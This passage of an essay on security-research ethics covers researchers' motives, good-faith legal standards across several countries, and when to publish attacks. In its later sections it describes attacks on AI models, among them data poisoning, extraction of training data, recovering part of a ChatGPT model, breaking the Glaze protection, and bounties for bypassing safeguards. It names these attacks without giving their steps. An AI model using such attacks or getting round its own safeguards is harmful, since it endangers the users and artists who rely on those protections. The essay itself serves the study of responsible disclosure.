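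Someone who cared only about the puzzle would have had no reason to keep the solution secret, and publishing it might have made him famous on campus. If Carlini's account is right, he put other students' safety first. His stated reasons also concern the students, not himself, so on Arpaly's view he deserves some credit.

It is harder to say how much credit Carlini deserves for keeping quiet. Arpaly suggests judging the depth of people's concern partly by how much it takes to stop them from acting on it, and Carlini gave up very little by keeping quiet. Silence may also have protected him, because a student who admits to finding a way into the enrolment system could get into trouble, so a student who was merely frightened would have kept quiet too.

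Carlini also doesn't say whether he told anyone at the university. He writes that nobody was left who could fix the system, but one of his reasons is that fixing it would take "them" a while. If he told no one, the administrators had no chance to add a precaution, such as checking with students before processing a withdrawal, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. A more worried student might have kept looking for someone to tell. Carlini seems to have become more persistent since then. In the same essay, he asks readers how to contact the Malaysian government about a flaw in its immigration system, which he had kept to himself for a few months because he couldn't find anyone to report it to.

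Carlini chose this example many years later, in reply to a charge that he didn't care about people. He thinks he had never mentioned the flaw in public before, so readers can't compare his account with anything he said at the time. The story is good evidence that he now understands why publishing would have been dangerous, but it can't show that this was why he kept quiet as a first-year student.

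### The case against curiosity

At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, described how curiosity can go wrong. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, and suggested that a better design for the hydrogen bomb had weakened his earlier opposition to building one.

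The scientists in Oppenheimer's remark asked whether the weapon would work before they asked whether they should make it, and by then it was much harder to say no. The remark doesn't suggest that they wanted anyone to die. An exploit writer who has spent three months on a difficult program may feel the same reluctance to leave it unpublished. The exploit writers who spoke to Al Alsadi and colleagues felt a milder pull, as pride in their skill drew them towards more dangerous work.

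Virtue ethicists judge people by their character as well as by what they do, so they can fault a researcher for being indifferent to possible victims even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose two researchers each buy a used hospital pump to test. One makes sure it can no longer connect to the hospital's network, and the other never thinks about it. Neither pump is connected, so no patient is in danger. But the second researcher was lucky, and a hospital would have good reason not to hire her.

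This seems right, and Arpaly's account helps explain why. She points out that people notice more about what they care about, as a bird-lover notices a bird on the roof. So failing to think of the patients is some evidence of not caring much about them, though tiredness or inexperience could also explain it.

Still, the fault here is indifference, and people can enjoy their work without being indifferent to its effects. A surgeon may love operating and also worry about her patients. Carlini's defenders can therefore accept the virtue ethicist's criticism of indifference and deny that it applies to him.

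### Ambition, malice and grievance

Arpaly distinguishes two ways of deserving blame. If Jeanne is rude to Joseph just to let off steam after a long day, she is at fault for ignoring his feelings, but wanting to let off steam isn't wrong. If she is rude because she enjoys hurting him, she deserves more blame, because that desire in itself conflicts with morality.

Like wanting to let off steam, curiosity and ambition can lead to good or bad work, and a researcher deserves blame only for what these motives lead him to ignore. Solving the problem may satisfy his curiosity, but an ambitious researcher still needs an audience, and a frightening flaw that nobody has fixed will attract a bigger one.

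In *Responsible Disclosure?*, the security specialist Daniel Miessler objects to breaking into every computer one can find for a conference talk, and to selling an exploit to the highest bidder to retire early. He thinks these are wrong because they put the discoverer's fame or money above avoiding harm to other people. By that test, a researcher who wants fame but waits for the fix before publishing has done nothing wrong.

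A malicious researcher usually deserves more blame than an ambitious one who does the same harm. But Arpaly adds that deep indifference can be worse than mild malice. Someone who sells criminals a way into a hospital's computers, only for the money, is much worse than someone who enjoys embarrassing a rival at a conference.

Grievance is harder to judge as a motive because the researcher's complaint may be justified. If a company ignored his report or refused to pay him, he is entitled to be angry and to say so publicly. But he deserves blame if he tries to punish the company by releasing something that will hurt its customers.

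### Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft

In early April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published an exploit that let someone with limited access to a Windows computer take full control of it. "I was not bluffing Microsoft and I'm doing it again," he wrote, according to TechRepublic's *'BlueHammer' Exploit Targets Windows, Potentially Impacting 1 Billion+ Devices* (2026). Will Dormann, an independent analyst, confirmed that the exploit worked.

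Microsoft fixed the flaw in its monthly update, but the researcher soon released two more exploits. Xakep's *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026) describes him as openly seeking revenge on the Microsoft team that handles vulnerability reports. The security company Huntress found that attackers began using the first exploit on 10 April, a few days before the fix, and the other two on 16 April.

The researcher accused the team of ignoring his reports, withholding rewards, closing his account and threatening to ruin his life. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*, he also wrote that somebody had broken an agreement and "left me homeless with nothing". Outsiders can't easily check these claims. SC Media's *Another PoC exploit released by 'BlueHammer' leaker after Microsoft dispute* includes his claim that he first submitted a report, which Microsoft dismissed, but SecurityWeek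 wrote that he hadn't reported several of the flaws. Both accounts may be true, since he released so many flaws.

In September, he revealed his name. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, identifies him as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. Arghire (2026) reports in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* that he was still releasing exploits in November.

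Even if everything Naceri says about Microsoft is true, he deserves serious blame. The people he exposed to attack hadn't ignored his reports or taken his money. He might not have expected criminals to use the first exploit so quickly, but he kept releasing exploits after they had used three. He also released the August exploit hours after Microsoft's monthly update, which risked leaving users without a fix for weeks. Someone who mainly wanted to warn users would have had no reason to choose that day. He was evidently willing to let users suffer so that he could hurt Microsoft, though his conduct doesn't show that he wanted them to suffer.

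Microsoft may deserve blame as well, but blaming one side doesn't excuse the other. In *Who's Really to Blame When a White Hat Goes Gray?*, Cherepanova (2026) considered a very similar dispute at an unnamed software company. She thought that mistreatment could not justify releasing an exploit, but that the company owed its customers a fair, prompt and respectful way of dealing with researchers. Customers are harmed when that relationship breaks down. The company doesn't have to meet every demand researchers make, but it should be clear about timing and pay, and deal with disputes before someone wants revenge.

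How much of this applies to Microsoft depends on facts that aren't public. Windows Central's *Microsoft fired the skilled people, leaving flowchart followers* repeats a harsh complaint about the company's response team, but its writer admits he can't tell who is right. If Microsoft dismissed an accurate report, it is partly responsible for its customers' exposure to that flaw. It is less responsible for flaws Naceri never reported, though it still sold the software that contained them.

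Microsoft's public response is easier to judge. It called the releases "never justifiable" and warned of legal action against people who put customers at risk. Other researchers took this as a threat, and Microsoft then said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research. The warning didn't stop Naceri, and it may have worried researchers who had done nothing wrong.

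### Accusing a colleague of not caring

Naceri's record supports public criticism of how he treats users. He knew that attackers were using his exploits, yet month after month he neither stopped nor waited for fixes, though he could have. Critics can say that he put his quarrel ahead of users' safety without claiming that he doesn't care about people in general. That broader criticism would be harder to prove, and users don't need it.

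If, as Carlini reports, Zhao told thousands of people that Carlini didn't care about improving security, he had much less evidence for that charge. Carlini had repeatedly broken the Zhao group's defences and, with Glaze, had not waited for a patch. A person could do all of that out of concern for those who rely on weak defences. To justify the charge, Zhao would have needed evidence that such concern couldn't easily explain, such as several cases in which Carlini knew that people would get hurt, could easily have prevented it, and didn't. He should also have asked Carlini for his side first. A reader of Cherepanova's column said that people should take anonymous complaints seriously but not "mistake seriousness for certainty", which is good advice here too.

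Carlini also made a claim about a colleague's motives. He guessed in his essay that Zhao was unhappy because Carlini breaks his things, but he offered little evidence beyond having broken them. Zhao may have been unhappy simply because he believed the attacks were bad for artists.

Even a true accusation may not be worth making in public. Arpaly notes that whether people deserve blame is a separate question from whether anyone should blame them. A company choosing someone to test its systems has good reason to ask whether a candidate has been careless with other people's safety, and a former colleague should answer honestly. Most people in an audience of 15,000 on a chat server have no such decision to make.

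These accusations could also make defences worse. Carlini points out that there is no standard test of whether a defence is secure, because the attack that matters is one designed to break that particular defence. Someone therefore has to volunteer to spend weeks on that attack, and he says few people want to. If volunteers expect a defence's makers to question their character, some will probably work on something else. Others will learn to claim more concern than they feel, which makes it harder to tell who is sincere.

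If Zhao thought that publishing the Glaze paper before a patch would hurt artists, he could have said which artists and how, and Carlini could have answered him with evidence. Carlini can do little to refute the claim that he doesn't care, except write an essay about his motives.

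## Good faith in law and in disclosure policies

A prosecutor may have to decide whether to charge someone who entered a hospital's computer without permission. The computer's logs can look the same whether that person meant to warn the hospital or to demand a ransom. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) points out that researchers often do the same things as criminals, so governments need a way to protect researchers without also giving criminals a defence.

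Several legal systems use a standard called good faith, which protects research that people do for security purposes and with care to avoid harm. They use it because a law that tested only for permission, though clear, would make a criminal of anyone who notices a flaw in a clinic's website, checks that it is real and tells the clinic. Many owners have never given permission for testing because they have never thought about it. The good faith standard combines purpose with conduct, and countries weigh the two differently.

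"Purpose" in these rules usually means intention, so someone who enters a system to look for flaws has that purpose whether she is bored, ambitious or worried about patients. But some rules are strict enough that her motive may matter too.

### The American charging policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against computer crime, forbids unauthorised access to computers and has no exception for security research. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge security research done in good faith (Marañon, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*, 2022). The policy is in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors.

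Under the policy, prosecutors should charge someone with access without authorisation only if nobody entitled to allow the access had done so and the person knew the facts that made it unauthorised. The person's reasons don't matter to this first test.

A researcher's motives matter when a prosecutor decides whether to bring a case. The prosecutor should decline if the evidence shows that "the defendant's conduct consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research". Both the conduct and the intent have to qualify, which excludes someone who meant to do research but wiped a database, as well as a thief whose early activity in a system resembled research.

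The department took its definition of good-faith security research from the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office. The definition requires a person to access the computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw. The word "solely" makes this a strict requirement about purpose. A man who looks for flaws in a company's email system but also wants to read his ex-wife's messages does not meet it, because he has a second purpose. The wording is also partly circular, because it uses the term "good-faith" to define good-faith research.

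The researcher must also work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This requirement is mainly about conduct, and a prosecutor can find out how many records she opened and whether she tested on a live system. The word "designed" makes her precautions matter more than the outcome, so a careful test that unexpectedly crashes a server could still qualify as good faith. A reckless test might not qualify, even if by luck it does no damage.

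Finally, the person must use what she learns "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that kind of device or service, or of the people who use it. This too can be checked against what she did, because there will usually be some record of who received the report and how else she used the information. "Primarily", unlike "solely", allows a second use, such as a conference talk after the fix.

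The US Department of Justice warns in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* that claiming to do research is "not a free pass", and it gives extortion as its example of bad faith.

Motive can still matter under another part of the policy. Prosecutors weigh how much a case would deter other people, and the need for deterrence is greater when the conduct is "particularly egregious or malicious". This puts a former employee with a grudge at more risk than a curious student. The prosecutor should still decline the case if the former employee's work meets the definition of good faith, but his spite may make it harder to convince anyone that it does.

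The DOJ's charging policy guides prosecutors but creates no rights for defendants, so researchers can't enforce it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns researchers not to treat it as a concrete assurance against liability, partly because it has no effect on civil claims. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that state laws against hacking can be even broader than the federal one. Companies can also sue over things other than access. St. Jude sued MedSec and Muddy Waters for defamation, and even a perfect safe harbour for computer access would not have covered that claim.

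The policy also barely applies to people who attack only their own machines. Someone who finds a flaw in a copy of Windows on her own laptop and publishes an exploit may endanger millions of people without entering anyone else's computer.

### Five approaches to good faith

The Register of Copyrights first wrote the definition for a different law. American copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks that protect software, sometimes even on a device they own. It allows temporary exemptions that come up for renewal every three years, and one of these covers security research.

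Belgium went further in 2023. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities* announced that, from 15 February, anyone without fraudulent or harmful intent could look for vulnerabilities in Belgian systems and had to report any they found. According to DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023), the rules even protect employees who test their own organisation's systems. The rules are now in a statute of April 2024, and Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* sets out the current conditions.

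Portugal published its law in December 2025. It was due to come into force on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Dutch prosecutors work from a policy, which the Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) summarises in English in *What is ethical hacking / Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2024). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, mentions researchers only in its introductory text, in recital 75.

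| Rule | Legal force | Purpose | Conduct | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption | Binding but temporary | Solely good-faith security research | A lawfully acquired device, or the owner's permission; precautions against harm; findings used primarily for security | No express limit |
| Belgium | Statute | No fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Only necessary steps; a short report within 24 hours and a full one within 72; no publication without official consent | None, unless agreed beforehand |
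| Portugal | Statute | Sole intention of finding vulnerabilities, in order to improve security | Immediate report; no phishing, password theft or other listed methods; data deleted within 10 days of the fix | No intention of economic gain beyond professional pay |
| Netherlands | Prosecution policy | A substantial public interest | No more than necessary, and no less intrusive way available | No general ban on rewards |
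| Cyber Resilience Act, recital 75 | Encouragement to governments | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Under Recital 75, EU countries should, as far as possible and in line with their own law, address the problems that researchers face, including the risk of prosecution, but this offers little help to a researcher on trial.

Horst, Jansen and Scherpenisse (2025), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure en notificatie in het licht van NIS2*, describe the Dutch system for protecting researchers as largely informal and contrast it with Belgium's, which is set out in statute. NextJenSecurity counts the Netherlands among the countries that have passed protective legislation, but Horst et al.'s account is more detailed and fits the prosecutors' documents.

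Belgium's statute requires that researchers not have certain bad intentions, while Portugal's requires that they have a particular good intention and no other. Belgium's approach resembles McMahan's view that people need only avoid acting for wrongful reasons. A Belgian student who enters a system out of curiosity, with no plan to defraud or harm anyone, meets the intent requirement without having to prove concern for the public.

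The Belgian centre also suggests how researchers can show good intentions. When possible, they should identify themselves to the organisation before or during the work, for example by labelling the traffic they send. The centre says that researchers who can demonstrate a flaw on a small scale must not go further. The Carna botnet would have failed that condition, since a few devices would have been enough to show how badly such devices were protected.

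The United Kingdom has been slower to act. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* reports that on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to update the Computer Misuse Act and was exploring a statutory defence for researchers who follow certain rules. Defendants can't use such a defence until it becomes law, and its effect would depend largely on whether it also requires a particular purpose.

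### Good purposes in Dutch courts

The Dutch public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie) published three court cases as guidance in *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020). In each, the court accepted that the defendant had served a substantial public interest but still found that he had broken the law.

One defendant had overheard a login code and password for a medical website. He used them to look at patients' files, and returned the next day with another person to look at more and print some. His companion phoned the organisation that managed the data and, straight afterwards, a regional broadcaster. In 2013 the court held that one or two files would have been enough to demonstrate the problem, and that the pair should have given the people responsible time to respond before going to the press.

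In a 2018 case, a man got into a web server and copied a few people's personal and payment details by hand. He then wrote a program that copied the details of 80,000 people, and reported the flaw anonymously to the media without telling the organisation. The court thought he could have stopped after the first few records and left the organisation to work out the size of the leak.

A third man entered the computers of the Groene Hart Ziekenhuis, a hospital, and could see data on 496,064 patients. He told a journalist he trusted, knowing the journalist would give the hospital a chance to protect its data before publishing. The court thought this was an acceptable way to report. But after telling the journalist, he had logged in again and, by his own account, searched the medical data for a Dutch celebrity. The court convicted him in 2014 because neither the login nor the search was necessary.

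The court came closest to judging motive when it considered the celebrity search, which looks like plain nosiness. But the court could condemn the search without deciding why he made it, because a researcher who searched for the same celebrity out of concern for her privacy would have opened the same records and had no more need to.

Purpose can still matter in the Netherlands. According to the prosecutors' guidance, a court can consider whether special circumstances justified a break-in only if the suspect has made a statement about his intentions. A lawyer may well advise an honest researcher to say nothing, but she may lose her best defence if she stays silent.

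The Openbaar Ministerie also recognises that ethical hackers make several decisions in a short time, often without knowing all the policies, and tells prosecutors to take this into account. If prosecutors find that a suspect followed the disclosure rules, they should normally close the case under the code for someone wrongly treated as a suspect. This is better for the researcher than merely stopping the prosecution, because prosecutors accept that she had a justification.

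Horst and colleagues still think the results are hard to predict. An inexperienced researcher may believe she is acting ethically, but prosecutors may disagree with her about what was proportionate. That uncertainty comes mainly from the rules on conduct, so removing purpose tests would not eliminate it.

### Six reasons under two tests

Suppose six researchers each enter a clinic's booking system without an invitation. They open no more records than they need to, damage nothing, and immediately tell everyone the law requires them to tell. Five are motivated by curiosity, money, fame, grievance and concern for users, respectively. The sixth has bet that the share price of the system's maker will fall. The table applies the wording of the American definition and the Portuguese law to each researcher, though a court or prosecutor might read either text differently.

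| Reason | US Justice Department's definition | Portugal's law |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Probably passes | Probably passes, if she also means her report to improve security |
| Hope of a reward | Probably passes | Fails, unless the money is ordinary professional pay |
| Fame | Probably passes | Unclear |
| Grievance | Probably passes | Unclear, and probably fails if he also means to embarrass the company |
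| Concern for users | Passes | Passes |
| Bet on the share price | Probably fails | Fails |

Who passes the American tests of good faith depends heavily on how the word "solely" is read. If it covers everything a person hopes to get out of the work, hardly anyone will pass, since bug hunters rate money, learning and enjoyment above altruism. Most will pass if it covers only what they enter the computer to do, which is to test for flaws.

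The narrower reading fits the rest of the definition better. The definition lets researchers put their findings to a second use as long as the main use is security, which would make little sense if security had to be their only motive. But when the department announced the policy, its deputy head praised researchers "who root out vulnerabilities for the common good". A prosecutor who took that to describe everyone the policy protects might be less sympathetic to a researcher motivated by money.

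Of the policy's terms, "primarily" is the hardest to apply to the bet, because the researcher uses the same information both to warn the company and to make money from its shares. If she earns a million dollars and the repair protects 400,000 patients, there is no obvious way to decide which use was the main one. Prosecutors have another reason to be wary, because the policy requires them to consider whether the access raises concerns about "market integrity".

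The bet fails Portugal's legal test because the researcher must not intend to gain economically from her actions. The freelancer who sends a polite report and hopes for a reward fails for the same reason, although he has not put patients at risk. A salaried tester who does the same thing passes, because the law makes an exception for professional pay. The law also exempts acts the owner has consented to from punishment, so a hunter working within an advertised bounty programme should be safe. The rule on money therefore mostly affects people who look for flaws uninvited and hope to be paid.

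The desire for fame is harder to classify. Recognition alone isn't an economic advantage, but a job offer that results from it might be, and many security researchers first become known through a conference talk. Portuguese courts would have to decide whether a researcher who expects the work to help their career intends to obtain "a promise of economic advantage".

NextJenSecurity quotes a draft amendment to the American computer crime law, written by the lawyer Harley Geiger, that would treat financial motives differently. The research must have the purpose of promoting security, but the word "solely" doesn't appear. A researcher also may not use an unpublished flaw "for any primarily commercial purpose" before telling the owner or the government's coordinating body. A short-seller who placed a large bet and then published would break this rule, but one who told the maker first would not.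 Neither would a freelancer who reported a flaw and hoped for a reward. The word "primarily" means that motive would still matter, but compliance would depend mostly on the order of events, which is easier to prove.

### Andrew Auernheimer and AT&T

In 2010, Daniel Spitler found that a website of the American phone company AT&T gave out the email addresses of iPad owners. He and Andrew Auernheimer, an internet provocateur known as "weev", collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. In November 2012, a New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer of identity fraud and of conspiring to access AT&T's computers without authorisation. The judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

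Auernheimer's own words did him a lot of harm. Prosecutors relied on online chats that they said showed the two men wanted to damage AT&T and promote themselves. In one exchange quoted in the criminal complaint, an acquaintance suggested betting against AT&T's shares before the news came out. Auernheimer replied that this would be illegal for him but that the acquaintance could go ahead. Prosecutors also cited a Reddit post he wrote before his sentencing, in which he said he regretted giving AT&T the chance to fix the flaw and would not be as nice next time.

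In April 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because the government had held the trial in the wrong place, New Jersey. Both men and AT&T's servers had been elsewhere at the time. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether collecting addresses from a public website was a crime, though it remarked that nobody at trial had shown that the men got past a password or similar barrier.

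Auernheimer's statements were reasonable evidence of his motives, and a judge could consider them at sentencing as a sign of what he might do next. They could not settle whether the website was open to the public. Someone with kinder motives would not have had an easy case for good faith either, because a handful of addresses would have proved the flaw and 114,000 were copied. The Dutch court that objected to the copying of 80,000 records would presumably have objected to this as well.

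### Safe harbours for testing AI models

People who test AI models often have an account and permission to type whatever they like, so they may not need to break into anything. They are more likely to break the company's terms, which commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards. A company can respond by closing the account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was collecting examples of its image generator reproducing frames from well-known films.

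Many companies had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws in good faith, but these promises did not necessarily cover someone who got a model to give dangerous advice or produce racist text. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies protect this kind of work too. They would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed established disclosure rules, and would stop suspending researchers' accounts for it. The paper suggested that independent reviewers could decide which researchers got protected access, so that companies would not choose their own critics.

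The promise not to sue would depend mainly on conduct, since researchers would qualify by following the rules. The protection for accounts could in practice depend on affiliation, because a reviewer who has to approve strangers will find it easiest to approve people from universities. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed might have trouble getting approved.

In October 2024 the US Register of Copyrights declined to recommend exempting research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks. She concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from copyright law would not remove those difficulties. For example, an exemption can't restore a closed account, even if the researcher acted in good faith. Her reasoning did not depend on the researchers'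 motives.

Longpre and a larger group of colleagues returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, agreed rules of engagement for researchers, and disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours. They also proposed a way to send a report to every company it affected, since a trick that works on one model may work on others. These proposals almost entirely concern conduct, so someone who attacks models for fun could still use the reporting form.

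Companies have also offered access on much narrower terms. In July 2025, OpenAI advertised a $25,000 reward for getting past the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and those accepted had to sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions seem defensible when a successful attacker might obtain dangerous biological information, but they let the company choose its testers and control what they may publish.

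In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published safe harbour terms that companies can adopt for their AI systems. A company that adopts them treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, and makes limited exceptions to its terms of service. The terms also cover researchers without a university or employer. Because the terms require good faith, a company could still dispute a researcher's purpose. They also don't protect anyone who tests the systems of a company that hasn't adopted them.

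### Should the law ask about purpose at all?

The best reason to ask about purpose is that conduct can be ambiguous when the police have to act. A Belgian researcher has 24 hours to make a first report. If investigators find two intruders who have been in a hospital's system for three hours and taken nothing, the one who planned to report the flaw has so far behaved the same as the one who planned to sell it. Investigators could tell them apart if they found a message in which the second intruder offered access to a buyer.

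A rule about purpose can also cover abuses that nobody thought to list. A lawmaker who had never heard of MedSec might ban threats and demands for money but overlook bets on a company's share price. A requirement that researchers work for the sake of security would still give a prosecutor some grounds to object to such a bet.

But purpose is hard to prove, and the evidence for it often comes from what people have said. Carlini's remark that he attacks systems mainly because it's fun would be strong evidence for a prosecutor who took "solely" in its broad sense. A colleague with the same reasons who had only ever spoken about protecting the public would be safer, so a purpose test applied this way favors people who talk carefully, whether or not they mean well.

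The uncertainty may also discourage people from reporting. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* argues that unclear laws discourage research and slow down reports. HackerOne makes its money from bug reports, so it has an interest in more of them, but Horst and colleagues also think that some Dutch researchers may keep quiet because they can't foresee the consequences of reporting. Many researchers in the 2016 American survey were wary of legal action. None of this evidence separates fear of purpose tests from fear of the law in general.

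A conduct-only rule would list what researchers may and may not do, and protect everyone who kept to the list. *How to recognize a good faith cybersecurity researcher* comes fairly close to this, describing good faith largely as behaviour, such as avoiding damage, reporting the flaw, and not withholding the details to get paid. It recommends that researchers who get no response from the owner wait at least 60 days before publishing a software flaw, or 180 days for a physical one such as a faulty lock. A conduct-only rule could deal with extortion without judging motives, because a threat is an act. It would also treat the resentful former employee and the worried nurse alike if they sent the same report.

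People also disagree about conduct. Under that document, viewing or copying data doesn't count as damage. A researcher in the Netherlands who relied on this and copied 80,000 records could be convicted.

Clear conduct rules can also discourage reporting if they are too strict. In Belgium, researchers who want protection may not publish without the national centre's consent, even if the owner never repairs the flaw. Horst and colleagues quote a critic, De Vaere, who says that the centre seems to consent only rarely and that this takes the pressure off organisations to fix serious problems. Horst and colleagues think the rule, though clear, may lead researchers not to report at all.

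The objection to rules that judge only conduct is therefore partly right. Lawmakers can't foresee every abuse, and they shouldn't have to protect an intruder whose messages show that he planned to sell what he found. But this supports a rule against particular bad intentions, such as intent to defraud, extort or harm, and not a requirement that researchers have only one good reason for their work. So Belgium's condition on intent is better than Portugal's, though Belgium's rule on publication is worse than Dutch practice.

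If a researcher has opened few records, damaged nothing and reported promptly, it seems fair to presume good faith and make the prosecution prove bad faith. That presumption would protect even the freelancer who secretly plans to threaten the company, unless he made the threat or investigators found evidence of the plan.

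## When and how an attack should be published

A researcher who has found a real vulnerability, and has done nothing wrong in finding it, still has to decide when to publish. Carlini's essay about Glaze proposes a way to decide based on the vulnerability, regardless of the researcher's motives.

### Patchable and unpatchable vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is patchable if its repair also protects the people already exposed to it. Websites are the standard example, because the owners can change the code on their own server and every visitor is safe from then on. A successful attack on a widely used cipher would be unpatchable. Programmers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Carlini treats these as the two ends of a spectrum, and his argument about timing goes roughly like this:

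1. Publishing an attack informs both the people at risk and the people who might harm them.
2. If a fix can protect those already exposed, a delay lets the fix arrive before the attackers learn the method.
3. If no fix can protect them, they will be just as exposed after the delay as before it.
4. During the delay, other people who don't know about the problem will start to rely on the system, and they will be exposed too.
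5. So the less patchable a vulnerability is, the sooner the researcher should publish.

The second step has good support. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Few organisations can install a fix that quickly, and even fewer can write one.

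The fourth step assumes that people can stop relying on the system when they hear the news. Students at Berkeley couldn't stop relying on the enrolment system, so Carlini kept quiet about its flaw.

In *Why Cooperate?*, McLaughlin and Gogan (2015) proposed a stricter rule for outsiders, who should be the first to disclose a vulnerability only if they can supply a complete fix. They used Kant to argue that anyone who knows of a vulnerability has a duty to tell customers, who can't make rational decisions about a product without the facts. They used utilitarianism to decide the timing. The risk that criminals will find the vulnerability grows every day, so the maker should announce it once that risk is as large as the one customers would face after an announcement.

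That rule works badly for an unpatchable vulnerability. Nobody can supply a complete fix, so outsiders would have to stay silent forever. The model also leaves out people who start using a product during the delay, and Carlini's argument depends on them.

### Carlini's disclosures about AI

When Carlini began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, hardly anyone was using them. He told the people whose models he had broken, checked that his papers had no mistakes, and published without waiting. He became more careful as companies started to build products on these models.

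In a later paper, Carlini and his colleagues showed that poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, was practical for less than $100. They told the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the paper came out. He published anyway because no single owner could fix poisoning in general, and other people needed to know that it was possible. He had done much the same with his first research paper, about browser extensions. The developers repaired the particular flaws, and he then published so that others could avoid the same kind of mistake.

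Another attack recovered part of a model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI could change its service, so Carlini gave it time to do so before publishing. Lent and colleagues mention the paper on the attack as a good example of coordinated disclosure. A week after the paper came out, someone else who had found the attack independently published it too. An embargo, or agreement not to publish before a certain date, binds only the people who made it, so a much longer one would probably not have kept the attack secret.

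Carlini has also developed attacks that make models reveal parts of the private data they were trained on. He usually publishes these attacks at once, since a delay gives other developers time to train models on sensitive data and release them. But he waited 90 days to publish an attack on ChatGPT, because OpenAI could change the service for all its users.

These cases fit the argument well, though Carlini chose them himself. They also suggest that two copies of the same AI model can be at different places on the spectrum. A company can add a safeguard to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Even the company's own copy may be hard to fix, because some faults are so deeply embedded that, as Lent and colleagues point out, removing them would require very expensive retraining.

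### The argument applied to Glaze

Carlini considers Glaze unpatchable because no update can change the copies that other people have already saved. He concludes that publishing the attack as early as possible was "strictly better", but his argument doesn't support a claim that strong.

Suppose artists have already posted a million pictures that rely on Glaze. While the attack is secret, people misuse 0.1% of these pictures each week, perhaps because a few people have worked out their own method. Publishing the attack raises the weekly rate to 0.3%, but it also ends new reliance on Glaze, because artists who hear the news stop posting pictures they can't protect.

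If the researchers wait 13 weeks to publish, the million pictures are misused at the lower rate during that time. The delay postpones 2,000 misuses a week (0.2% of a million pictures), or 26,000 in all. But artists keep posting. If they post 50,000 pictures a week, the delay exposes another 650,000, and at 0.3% a week these will be misused about 101,000 times in the year after publication.

| New pictures a week | Extra pictures exposed | Misuses postponed | Misuses added |
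|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 650,000 | 26,000 | about 101,000 |
| 5,000 | 65,000 | 26,000 | about 10,000 |

So early publication is much better if Glaze is growing quickly, but delay is better if only 5,000 new pictures appear each week. In general, let *N* be the number of pictures already exposed and *n* the number that artists add each week. Let *a* and *b* be the weekly rates of misuse before and after publication, *D* the length of the delay in weeks, and *H* the number of weeks over which we count the harm to the new pictures. Delay is better when

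$$N(b-a)D > nD\,bH$$

*D* appears on both sides and cancels. With these rates, the two sides are equal at about 12,800 new pictures a week. Above that number any delay does more harm than good, and below it a longer delay is better, at least until the rates change.

This also shows the weakest point in Carlini's argument, his claim that with an unpatchable vulnerability, nearly all the damage has already been done. If that were true, publication would not raise the rate of misuse, *a* and *b* would be equal, and waiting would achieve nothing. But a picture can be exposed without having been misused, so the artists who posted the first million pictures benefit from every week in which most mimics don't know the method, even if no fix will ever protect those pictures.

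The calculation overstates the benefit of delay, because some of the 26,000 postponed misuses will still happen later. It also overstates the benefit of early publication, because it assumes that every artist who hears the news will stop posting, and many artists need to show their work to get commissions. If only a fifth of the new pictures stayed off the web, early publication would prevent about 20,000 misuses, which is fewer than the delay would postpone.

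Nobody has measured the real values, so the sum can't prove whether Carlini and his co-authors were right to publish when they did. They and Zhao would have needed to argue about how many artists relied on Glaze, how fast that number was growing, and how mimics and artists would respond to the paper, because the result depends on these factors. It would be the same whether the researchers had attacked Glaze for fun, for a promotion or out of concern for illustrators.

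### What an update can protect

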